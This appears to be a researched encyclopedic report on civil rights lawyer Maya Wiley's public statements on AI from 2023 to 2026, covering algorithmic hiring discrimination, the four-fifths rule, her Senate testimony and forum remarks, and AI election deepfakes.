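# Maya Wiley's public statements on artificial intelligence and civil rights, 2023 to 2026

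## Who Maya Wiley is and where she has spoken about AI

Maya Wiley is an American civil rights lawyer. Since May 2022 she has been president and CEO of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (the Leadership Conference), a Washington coalition of more than 240 national organizations. Since 2023 she has argued to senators, to Vice President Kamala Harris and to the press that artificial intelligence is a civil rights issue. Her basic claim is that software used in deciding who gets a job, a loan or a home can widen the gaps between races, income groups and sexes, and that companies should have to find such problems before they harm anyone. She has also warned about the effects of AI-generated falsehoods on elections.

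Wiley came to the subject through litigation and city government. She has a psychology degree from Dartmouth and a law degree from Columbia, and early in her career she worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan. After the September 11 attacks she founded the Center for Social Inclusion, a policy group concerned with structural racism (some biographies call her a co-founder). The group's subjects already included the digital divide, according to The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' 2022 announcement of her present job. She was counsel to New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, from 2014 to 2016, then chaired the city's police watchdog, taught at the New School, and was a legal analyst for NBC News and MSNBC. In 2021 she ran for mayor and came third in the Democratic primary.

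### Broadband, kiosks and a city task force

Wiley's technology work began with broadband. In January 2014, in The Nation's *To Help Connect the Two New Yorks*, she urged the incoming mayor, Bill de Blasio, to build community broadband. Her model was Red Hook, a poor Brooklyn neighborhood in the flood zone, where a youth organization that needed fast internet for its own programs ended up training residents to install a free outdoor network. Soon afterwards, de Blasio offered her the job of counsel and assigned her the broadband problem, as she recalled two years later in The Nation's *Broadband City*.

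*Mayor de Blasio Announces Up to $10 Million Investment in Free Broadband* (New York City Mayor's Office, July 2015) described a project, led by Wiley's office, to connect more than 16,000 residents of five public housing developments. By 2016 the city had pledged $70 million over ten years for free or low-cost wireless service. In her article that year, Wiley wrote that big telecommunications companies tend to have no business model for people who can't pay, so the city must hold them to the rules and demand transparency. She later made a similar argument about AI firms.

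The LinkNYC program tested that view, and it is the weakest part of her record. Wiley helped negotiate the deal, under which a private consortium would replace pay phones with free Wi-Fi kiosks and recover the cost from advertising. The City, a local news outlet, reviewed the results while she was running for mayor. The consortium had promised 7,500 kiosks within a decade and had installed 1,824, most of them in dense areas such as Manhattan where advertising sells. The city official then in charge said the plan had assumed more than $3 billion in revenue, about a tenth of which had arrived. Wiley's defenders replied that the idea dated from the previous mayor, that she left behind a sound broadband plan, and that federal regulators under President Trump then restricted what the city could do. Both accounts can be true. The episode supports her point that companies pursue profit unless a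 contract stops them, but she helped negotiate this contract.

Wiley's AI work grew directly out of her service on the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force while she was at the New School. An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or house. A 2018 city law required the mayor to convene experts on the systems that city agencies use. The law called for recommendations on how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could find out whether a system disproportionately affected people of a given race, sex, age or disability, and what the city should do for those harmed (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). Wiley later made similar demands of private companies.

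The task force had trouble with the first step. Its members found that it is not always clear what counts as a "decision", and a broad reading of the law could include an ordinary spreadsheet. They made advisory recommendations by consensus, so none can be attributed to Wiley individually. Another member, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the city had stonewalled requests for basic information about its algorithms and that the report showed "a clear bias" toward the city's use of them. If Whittaker was right, even a panel with a legal mandate could not get the information it requested from its own government, which is a problem for anyone who wants to govern algorithms by committee.

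Before 2023, Wiley also founded the Digital Equity Laboratory at the New School. The New School's *Digital Equity Laboratory* lists the lab's subjects as internet access, online privacy and the risks of "smart city" technology for vulnerable communities. The Senate Rules Committee's biography of Wiley also lists a post on the Atlantic Council's Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web. The task force published its report, the Atlantic Council's *Scaling trust on the web* (2023), in June 2023, and the first panel at the launch was about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

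### The Leadership Conference and its Center

The civil rights and labor figures Roy Wilkins, A. Philip Randolph and Arnold Aronson founded the Leadership Conference in 1950 to lobby for civil rights laws. In the 1960s it campaigned for the main federal laws against discrimination in employment, voting and housing. Its members have included the American Civil Liberties Union, the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club. Wiley heads both the Leadership Conference and its sister organization, the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which dates from 1969 and does research and public education.

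Wiley used to be a television analyst, giving her own opinions. As president of a coalition, she speaks for organizations that do not agree about everything and have traditionally settled their positions by majority consent. Her public statements therefore lean toward what the members share, and she usually includes something she wants Congress or a company to do. The statements are good evidence of what organized civil rights groups in the United States want from AI policy, but weaker evidence of how AI systems behave. Her claims about the systems are only as strong as the studies and cases behind them.

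The Center for Civil Rights and Technology (the Center) is the coalition's attempt to have more of that expertise in-house. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2023) announced it on September 7, 2023, six days before Wiley took part in a Senate forum on AI. The Education Fund made the announcement alone, but The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* now describes it as a joint project of the two organizations. Explaining the reason for the Center, Wiley called AI, especially generative AI, an "inflection point" for the country and said that it "must work for people and society and not harm them." She named disinformation (false information spread to deceive), deepfakes (realistic AI-made audio, images or video of things that did not happen) and discrimination as the harms she meant.

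The Center's first tasks were to press for civil rights protections in any AI law or regulation, publish papers, set up an advisory board and hold meetings. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House science office under President Biden, joined as Wiley's senior adviser. At the launch, Nelson argued that building the technology may be the easier part, and that turning good values into institutions and policies is harder. The Center held its first major event in February 2024. Axios (2024) listed a member of Congress, a federal trade commissioner and a Mozilla policy director among the speakers. Two months later the Center had an advisory council of civil rights leaders and academics. Wiley told Axios (2024) that academic perspectives would be "essential to guiding the civil rights community."

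As the staff grows, there are also more people whose words readers could mistake for Wiley's. In September 2026 the Center published *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a booklet of essays on hiring software, data centers, immigration surveillance and voting. Wiley wrote none of the essays, and according to a note at the front, the authors' opinions are their own unless otherwise noted. At the Center's annual meeting in May 2026, Wiley gave the opening remarks, but Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the Center's vice president, gave the detailed policy agenda that appears in the published transcript.

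### Where her statements are

Wiley prepared her fullest arguments on AI for the Senate in September 2023. On September 13, she took part in the Senate AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, technology executives and advocates. She also testified on AI and elections before the Senate Rules Committee that month. Testimony allows for examples and specific requests, and it enters a public record where opponents can examine and criticize it.

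Her interviews and press quotations are shorter. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights lists a CNN appearance about the forum and AI regulation. Two press quotations appear in the alumni news of the Skadden Fellowship Foundation, where she was once a fellow. *Maya Wiley Urges Vice President Harris to Protect against Discriminatory AI* (2023) relays what she told theGrio, a Black news site, in July 2023 after a roundtable with Harris. *Maya Wiley Raises Civil Rights Concerns to Biden-Harris Administration over Harmful A.I* (2023) relays her comments to the New York Times that November, when she praised a speech by Harris as a "counterweight" to the technology industry. In each case a reporter chose a few of her words and the foundation chose from those, so the quotations show her positions but little of her reasoning.

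The speeches have a similar problem, because the sources include little of what she said. Hendrix (2026) broadcast two short passages of her May 12, 2026, remarks in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, in which she tied technology to voting rights by asking whether "the people get to decide the shape of society." The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Maya Wiley* is a speaker's page for a 2025 AI symposium and contains her biography but none of her remarks. Press statements, such as her paragraph at the Center's launch, reliably give her official position, but it is hard to separate her wording from the coalition's. Social media posts can state a position but rarely have room for the reasoning behind it.

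A web search and a news search turned up no op-ed about AI under Wiley's byline, so anyone who wants her detailed case on AI has to piece it together from testimony. She has written on other subjects, including two articles on broadband. In February 2024 The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights publicized an op-ed about the FBI's illegal wiretaps of Martin Luther King Jr., which she and Derrick Johnson of the NAACP had written for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

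### Algorithmic discrimination and the four-fifths rule

Most of that case depends on the idea of algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified worse treatment, or worse results, for a protected group because of an automated decision system. Because the definition includes worse results, a system can discriminate even if nobody intended it to. US law addresses this through the theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. In employment, the theory is based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as Congress amended it in 1991.

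Suppose an employer uses software to screen résumés. One hundred people from group A apply and 60 pass. One hundred from group B apply and 40 pass. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.40, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is

0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B has 40 passes and would have needed 48 to reach 0.80.

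A ratio of 0.67 means that applicants from group B passed at two-thirds the rate of applicants from group A. With a hundred people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the software were equally likely to pass applicants from either group, a gap this wide would occur about once in 200 tries. If only ten people had applied from each group, with six passing from one and four from the other, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap.

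A ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove that anyone meant to discriminate, and it doesn't show the cause. Perhaps the software marks people down for gaps in employment, and more people in group B have taken time out to care for relatives. Perhaps the job needs a license that fewer of them hold. The ratio also doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law. Once an applicant has shown the disparity, the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The license requirement would probably pass that test, but the penalty for employment gaps might not. Even if the practice passes, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful method that would work as well. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove the process is fair, either. If 6,000 of 10,000 applicants pass from one group and 4,900 of 10,000 from the other, the ratio is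 0.82, but a gap of 1,100 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, says the legal question is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer who can't say why the software rejected applicants will struggle to show that the reason was related to the job.

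The rule of thumb may not last. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC currently interprets and applies them, including through the 1978 guidelines. Former equal employment officials responded that decades of Supreme Court decisions support the opposite conclusion and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they also objected to the opinion's premise that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related." Under that premise, a ratio of 0.67 would not be enough to require the employer to explain its selection procedure.

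Agencies have already begun to act on the opinion. The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on July 31, which the law firm NT Lakis expects to have limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Agencies cannot repeal the disparate impact provision, because Congress wrote it into the statute, but they can stop enforcing it. The rejected applicants in group B would then have to find a lawyer and bring the case themselves.

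## 2023: discrimination by algorithms and the duties of AI companies

In 2023 Wiley asked for rules that would apply while a company is still building and testing its AI system. A person rejected by a hiring program can sue only after the rejection, and must first learn that a program was involved. Wiley asked Vice President Kamala Harris for such rules in July, and raised them with senators and technology executives in September. By November Harris was making a similar case abroad.

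### The July meeting with Harris

On July 12, 2023, Vice President Harris met the leaders of ten consumer, labor and civil rights groups. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023), the leaders described harms that included AI-enabled scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and automated trackers that pushed warehouse workers to skip breaks.

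In TheGrio's *VP Harris meets with leaders on AI and civil rights concerns* (2023), Wiley said that AI could discriminate and also widen "the racial gaps, the income gaps [and] the gender gaps." She wanted the government to enforce existing laws, and mentioned Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She also wanted companies to find problems before they start, "because we'd rather prevent people from being harmed than litigate after they are."

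Title VI is narrower than her remark suggests. It bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin, but not sex, in programs that receive federal money. A hospital that takes Medicare payments has to obey it, but most private employers do not.

Nine days after the meeting, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Wiley said in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI Companies’ Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023) that the announcement showed the need for "real oversight, transparency and accountability." Eight more companies signed in September. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) notes that the commitments included thorough testing before release. The companies had therefore already accepted part of what Wiley wanted, but they had not accepted any penalty for failing to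 do it.

### From unequal records to unequal results

In an interview two days after the Senate forum, Wiley traced the dangers of AI first to the models and the people who create them, according to the episode description of Audioboom's *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (2023). Those people choose what a system should predict and which records it learns from. Wiley told CNN (2023) that the records come from "an unequal discriminatory society." A system that learns the patterns in them will tend to repeat the unequal treatment. In Axios' *Civil rights group starts center to monitor AI for hate speech* (2023), she said she had seen AI tools foster inequality without any hatred behind them.

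That explains how software could preserve a gap, but Wiley did not spell out how it could widen one. One way is through scale. A prejudiced manager can turn people away from one company, but if hundreds of companies buy the same screening program, the same applicants may fail everywhere they apply. The gap could also widen through feedback, because people who can't get jobs or loans have worse records the next time a program scores them.

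Her best example comes from health care, though she described it imprecisely. In TheGrio's account, she recalled a study of algorithms that treated Black and white patients differently because of how often they visited the doctor. She told Axios about a program for predicting hospitalization that left out people of color who lacked insurance or lived far from hospitals. Both seem to describe *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. The paper examined a program that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

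The problem was that the designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, not that Black patients were missing from that data. This supports Wiley's case better than her own retelling does, because adding more Black patients to the records would not have fixed the problem, but comparing the health of Black and white patients with equal scores would have revealed it before release.

Her other example was a hiring program at Amazon, which she said discriminated against women because most of its data came from the résumés of white men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program had learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and had marked down those containing the word "women's." The reported bias concerned sex, not race. Amazon abandoned the project and said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. The case is therefore good evidence that old records can produce a biased program,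 though it does little to show that such programs kept women from being hired. Amazon also found the fault itself, which is roughly what Wiley wants every company to be required to do.

### Inside the Senate forum

On September 13, 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine closed "AI Insight Forums." Miller counted 22 participants and more than 65 senators. About 60 percent of the participants came from technology companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Wiley was one of four advocates, by Audioboom's count. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that private sessions for technology giants were a "terrible precedent" for making law.

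Before the meeting, Seddiq quoted Wiley in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* as saying that the industry could not do the work without the "voices, viewpoints, and experiences" of the people affected. On CNN the next morning, she praised the senators for holding the discussion but described "a real power differential in the room" between those focused on people and companies focused on competition. She wanted more of the discussion to take place with the public.

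Schumer announced outside the meeting that everyone present had raised a hand when asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). Wiley confirmed this to CNN but thought it settled little, because the companies and the advocates disagreed about the purpose of regulation. She said many of those who favored regulation were also saying "don't do E.U." The European Union was then negotiating its AI law, and she credited it with taking the lead on privacy, transparency and the risks to marginalized groups.

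IBM's research director, Dario Gil, expressed the industry's position when he told Seddiq that any regulation should focus on the end use of AI and not on the underlying technology. The main difficulty for Wiley's idea of a duty on developers is that the maker of a general-purpose model can't test it for every job that an employer might later use it to fill. But an employer usually can't see the model's training data and may have too few applicants to detect a pattern of discrimination. A workable rule would have to divide the duty. The developer would test for common uses and disclose the results, and the employer would check what happens to its own applicants. Wiley did not say how to divide the duty in her 2023 interviews.

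CNN host Poppy Harlow suggested that facial recognition had gone wrong because mainly white men had created it, and asked Wiley how important it was to have diverse voices among the people building it. Wiley agreed that this was critical, but most of her answer was about data. She said police take biometric records from the people they arrest, and those people stay in the data even if prosecutors never charge them.

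Her point about arrests holds even if the software is equally accurate on every face. Suppose police have photographs of 40 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, and compare a suspect's picture with all of them. An innocent member of the first group is then twice as likely to be falsely matched. Hiring a more diverse team of engineers would not change that, although such a team might ask where the photographs came from.

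The forums produced a policy roadmap in May 2024, not a bill. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) recorded its poor reception.

### Five protections and the White House Blueprint

Two weeks after the forum, Wiley gave testimony that was mainly about elections but also asked Congress for five protections in AI law generally (Wiley, 2023, *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate*). The protections follow the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The Blueprint covers uses of AI from health care and banking to traffic control and human resources, according to The Hill's *Harris hosts talk with civil rights leaders*.

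| Protection | Wiley's request to Congress | The Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Developers work with diverse stakeholders to address risks and effects | Consultation with communities, testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards |
| Freedom from discrimination | Proactive, continuous and transparent measures to keep algorithms free of discrimination | Proactive and continuous measures, with independent evaluation |
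| Privacy | Protection through design and default settings | The same, plus control over how others use one's data |
| Notice | The public knows when AI is in use and understands its effects | The same, plus an explanation of how and why a system contributed to an outcome |
| Human alternative | A right to opt out and reach a human being | A right to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix the problem |

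Wiley's list follows the order of the Blueprint and repeats some of its wording, including "proactive and continuous" measures. Her list is shorter, and it is stricter in one place because it omits the Blueprint's qualification on opting out. Read literally, her version would let a person refuse AI in a spam filter as well as in a mortgage decision. The larger difference is that the Blueprint was guidance that companies did not have to follow, while Wiley asked Congress to write the protections into law.

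Alondra Nelson, who became Wiley's senior adviser less than three weeks before the testimony, had led the creation of the Blueprint at the White House, according to Miller. Nelson is a likely reason for the borrowing, though her appointment doesn't prove that she drafted the passage. The Blueprint was also public and had wide support among civil rights groups, and participants and officials at the July meeting had agreed to build on it.

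If the list became law, regulators would have to choose a measure of discrimination and decide how large a difference is acceptable, because no test can certify that an algorithm is "free of discrimination". To measure racial differences, a company needs to know or estimate people's race, which is hard to reconcile with collecting as little personal data as possible. The right to a human being also assumes that the human will judge independently of the software.

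### Whether existing law is enough

At the July meeting, Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office, raised the most direct objection to new rules. She told TheGrio that many of the feared harms "are already against the law." Four federal agencies had jointly promised to enforce that law against companies using AI. In the journal *Daedalus*, Walker (2024) agreed that product liability and civil rights statutes already apply, and argued for bringing in "the referees," meaning advocates and regulators. If a biased lender breaks the law with or without a computer, a separate AI law might add paperwork without changing the lender's basic duty.

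Wiley's reply was about timing. A ban on discrimination doesn't necessarily require a company to test a product before using it on people. Someone rejected by email has little reason to suspect an algorithm and no way to compare her score with other people's. Prabhakar did not really dispute this, since the administration was also working with Congress on new legislation.

The objection is also weaker than it was in 2023, because it depends on agencies that are willing to enforce the law, and the federal government has since turned against disparate impact. A duty to test would need willing enforcers too, but it would at least create records that an applicant's lawyer could demand.

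### Whether software is more biased than people

Another objection is that employers were biased before they used software. If a program is less biased than the manager it replaces, a rule that delays it does harm. Wiley told TheGrio that researchers had found race and gender bias in employment algorithms even after attempts to "control for overt discrimination." That finding does not show that these programs are more biased than the managers they replace.

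Two experiments published in 2025 allow a better comparison. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five AI models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent race and sex at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain differences in scores. The models gave women higher scores than comparable men and gave Black men lower ones. At a given score cutoff, the biases could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

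The result for Black men supports Wiley. The result for women goes against her prediction and suggests that a model's biases do not simply copy those in old records. After a model has learned from existing text, companies train it further, which may have pushed the scores the other way. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe the models employers use now.

A gap of 3 percentage points in selection rates could pass or fail the four-fifths rule, depending on how selective the employer is. If the employer selects 50 percent of one group and 47 percent of the other, the ratio is 0.94, which passes. If the rates are 10 and 7 percent, the ratio is 0.70, which fails. Selection rates for good jobs are usually closer to the second case.

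The best comparison for employers' own behavior is a experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and found that a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and some of those companies may have used screening software, but the gaps are similar in size. This evidence makes it hard to say that AI screening is much worse than ordinary hiring, or that it removes hiring bias.

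In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 participants choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. Some participants received advice from a simulated AI that favored one racial group. Participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice, but when the advice was biased, they favored the same group as the AI up to 90 percent of the time.

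The participants were volunteers, and professional recruiters with a stake in the result might resist the software's bias more. Still, people who showed no bias of their own adopted the software's, which supports Wiley's demand for testing before release. The finding also casts doubt on the fifth protection on her list, because a human reviewer who has already seen the AI's recommendation may do little to protect the applicant.

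### Present harms and "existential threats"

Wiley objected to the attention that catastrophic risk received at the forum. She said on CNN that Musk had told the room to worry about the end of civilization, not self-driving cars. "None of us want to live in Terminator world," she said, then sided with the computer scientist Deborah Raji, who had answered that AI was already hurting people and that self-driving cars were among the dangers. Wiley also said that Musk had 42,000 satellites in space. He had about 5,000 at the time; 42,000 was roughly the number his company hoped to launch.

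According to Audioboom's summary, Wiley complained that Musk had taken "the headlines and sound bites" while ignoring the other ways AI was affecting people's lives. She gave no reason to think an AI catastrophe was unlikely. Senators have limited time for both issues, but the laws addressing them need not conflict. A requirement to test powerful systems before release could cover both discrimination and catastrophic misuse, though the tests would have little in common.

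When President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, Wiley again said that AI had already caused real people pain. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023), she said this pain had come through "those who intend good, as well as those who intend harm," and contrasted AI's "gale force speed" with the "glacial pace of government oversight."

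Two days later, in a London speech the day before she appeared at an international AI safety summit, Harris called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demand global action (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to go to prison because of biased facial recognition. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

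Philosophers and AI researchers generally use "existential" for threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and Harris deliberately used the word more broadly. She had a fair point about whose losses count, but the broader usage is somewhat less clear because a wrongful arrest and an engineered pandemic call for different precautions.

Wiley approved of the speech. In New York Times comments that the Skadden Fellowship Foundation relayed, she said of Harris, "She's got real people who are the wind in her sails on this." In a letter co-signed by the NAACP and others, the coalition asked the administration to protect the public from both "current and potential harms." Harris had taken some of her cues on AI from civil rights and labor groups, according to Politico's *How Kamala Harris talks about AI* (2024), an interview with Wiley. It is hard to tell how much of that was due to Wiley,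 since nine other advocates were also at the July meeting.

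## September 2023: testimony on AI and elections

On September 27, 2023, two weeks after the AI forum, Wiley testified before the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, which handles federal election law. Besides the five general protections, her written statement described how she thought AI could damage elections by speeding up the existing problem of disinformation. According to the official hearing record, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), she told senators that disinformation predates AI and that this is "exactly why we should deepen our concern."

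### From voting laws to fake voices

Wiley credited the Voting Rights Act of 1965 with building trust in elections. She said this trust began to erode in 2010. Black voters and young voters had turned out in large numbers in 2008, and state legislators responded with identification requirements and other restrictions, which they justified with claims of voter fraud that research does not support.

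In 2013 the Supreme Court made voting restrictions easier to pass. The Voting Rights Act had required states and localities with a history of discrimination, many of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, so the requirement stopped applying almost everywhere. Wiley counted at least 33 new restrictions, in 20 states, that were in effect for the 2022 midterms.

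Wiley said that people who keep hearing that elections are full of fraud stop trusting them, and then more readily believe the next falsehood. She said generative AI produces these falsehoods faster and in greater volume. Citing the Brennan Center, a member of her coalition, she said the same false stories come back at every election, so AI models have already learned them from their training data. She added that someone with voters' personal information can use AI to target each voter with a different message.

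Wiley told the senators that voters of color and people who speak little English get more election disinformation. She said Spanish speakers in particular had been targeted with false information about voting. She also cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives targeted no group more than African Americans in 2016. In 2020, Facebook ads aimed at Latino and Asian communities in Chicago falsely called Joe Biden a communist.

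Wiley gives good evidence about targeting but little evidence that voting laws caused the distrust. She showed that restrictions and distrust grew during the same years, but by her own dates, trust began to decline three years before *Shelby County*. False claims of fraud may have led to the laws as much as the laws led to distrust, and she says elsewhere in the statement that such claims supported stricter laws. If so, restoring the old protections might not restore trust. Her warning about AI doesn't depend on why people became willing to believe lies, since AI can make lies easier to produce in any case.

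She gave four recent examples of AI fakes:

- A group supporting Ron DeSantis ran an ad in Iowa in which an imitation of Donald Trump's voice read words that he had posted online but never spoken.
- A fake video showed Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, making light of police killings.
- Another showed Senator Elizabeth Warren insisting that Republicans should be barred from voting.
- A fake of Biden announcing a military draft circulated first as an acknowledged deepfake, then without that context, and led to a misleading tweet with more than 8 million views.

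All four examples falsely attributed words to a politician. None gave voters a false date or polling place, although Wiley put that harm first in her spoken testimony. Her examples of intimidation did not involve AI. She described a viral YouTube video from Georgia that led to calls in Arizona for armed vigilantes to go to ballot drop boxes.

### The case against the platforms

Wiley spent more of her written statement on social media companies than on AI companies. Her coalition had written to the major platforms in May and October 2022, asking them to enforce their own rules consistently, address election falsehoods all year and act on falsehoods in languages other than English. She said the platforms had taken no meaningful steps on these requests and were especially lax with high-profile users. In June 2023 YouTube began to allow false claims about the outcome of the 2020 election, and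 the coalition asked it to reverse the decision.

She also objected to staff cuts. X, formerly Twitter, had about 1,500 employees left, a drop of roughly 80 percent, and had eliminated the team that dealt with disinformation. Meta had cut 21,000 jobs in nine months. These figures cover all employees, so they don't show how many moderators left. Her figures for YouTube are inconsistent. In one place she wrote that a single person was in charge of misinformation worldwide, and in another that one person handled political misinformation and two handled medical misinformation. Either number is tiny, but staffing is an indirect measure. A better one would be how much false content stayed up, and for how long. Outsiders can't easily find that out, which is why Wiley asked Congress to make the platforms hand over more data.

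Senator Alex Padilla asked Wiley about legal campaigns against academics who track disinformation. She answered that research institutions were already changing what they studied and how. If they cut back on this work while the companies withhold their data, few people will still be able to check her claims or the companies'.

Wiley's best answer to free speech objections is that the platforms are private companies. She pointed out to Senator Michael Bennet that the Constitution allows a private company to label, demote or remove posts. The First Amendment restricts the government, although senators who press a company to remove lawful posts come close to violating it.

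### The two advertising bills and their critics

Wiley endorsed two bills as "essential steps in the right direction." The first, the REAL Political Ads Act, would have required a disclaimer on political ads that use AI-generated images or video, according to the law firm Akin's *Introduction of the REAL Political Ads Act* (2023). The second, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, would have banned distributing materially deceptive AI audio or visual media about candidates for federal office, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the hearing and had introduced the ban with the Republican Josh Hawley, said it made exceptions for parody and satire.

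Wiley also asked Congress to have the Department of Homeland Security train election officials to detect AI abuses. She asked it to press the Justice Department to enforce voting rights law against people who use AI to keep voters of color from the polls.

Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University and former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, thought the bills addressed the wrong problem. "Distribution, not content generation, is the bottleneck for misinformation campaigns," he said, arguing that Photoshop and selective editing were already cheap enough ways to create misleading content.

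Suppose a group has $100,000 and spends $10,000 making false content and $90,000 spreading it. If AI makes the content free, the group can put all its money into distribution, and its reach grows by a factor of

100,000 / 90,000 ≈ 1.11,

or 11 percent. But suppose the group wants separate messages in Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese for dozens of neighborhoods, and making them would have taken half the budget. Free content would then double its reach. Chilson's argument works well for one ad that everybody sees and less well for the tailored messages that worried Wiley. He himself praised a tool that translates a video and makes the speaker appear to be speaking the new language. It would help a small campaign reach immigrants, and it would help someone who wants to lie to them.

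If Chilson is right about distribution, his point also strengthens Wiley's case against the platforms, because they control so much of it.

Chilson also objected to labels. Cameras use AI to focus, and editing software uses it to remove blemishes, so he expected a disclosure rule to cover nearly every campaign ad. Senator Bill Hagerty asked whether a campaign that used AI software to make Biden look younger could violate a ban on inauthentic images. Chilson said it potentially could, and asked why makeup and lighting should be treated differently. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free speech and technology group TechFreedom, added, "If everything has a disclosure, nothing has a disclosure." Klobuchar accepted much of this and said the question of which ads to label had been the most eye-opening part of the hearing. Wiley had not proposed a threshold for labeling, and her broader demand that the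 public know whenever AI is in use would also cover these routine uses.

Cohn mainly argued that the First Amendment protects even false political speech, so a law restricting it must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly drawn and restrict no more speech than necessary. He thought a ban on AI fakes would cover too little, because it would ignore deceptive editing done without AI, and too much, because a fabricated clip can make a fair point about a candidate. But he agreed that the government's interest is strongest when lies concern how, where and when to vote.

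Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, answered him more directly than Wiley did. Potter said a candidate may misrepresent an opponent's real words, as Mitt Romney's campaign did in 2012 when it cut lines from a speech by Barack Obama. He said that inventing words and putting them in the opponent's voice is different, because it deceives the audience about who is speaking. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, thought courts could draw the line by asking whether a falsehood was material. When Senator Jon Ossoff raised the example of a realistic video of a senator saying things she never said, Cohn agreed that some deception of this kind could in principle be regulated, but he doubted that anyone could write the law narrowly enough.

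Potter's distinction is a sound basis for a narrow ban, but it doesn't explain why the ban should apply only to AI, since a skilled impersonator can deceive the same voters. Chilson suggested regulating the deception whatever tool produced it. Wiley's testimony contains no reason to object, because many of the harms she described involved no AI.

The ban applied to fakes of federal candidates, so it apparently would also not have covered some of what she feared most, such as a fake county clerk announcing the wrong election day.

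### How often deepfakes fool people

When Senator Mark Warner asked whether AI called for precautions, Wiley cited a RAND study from "just last year." She said that from 30 or 33 percent to 50 percent of more than 2,500 people "took the deepfake to be accurate," and that repeated exposure made the problem worse.

The study is *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* (Doss, Mondschein and colleagues, 2023). Its findings were public before the journal published it. Challenger Center (2022), a research partner, described the study in August 2022. That November, RAND's *America May Not Be Ready for the Looming Tsunami of Deepfakes* (2022) reported that more than 2,000 people had been wrong over a third of the time. Wiley's date and figures are close to those in these early accounts.

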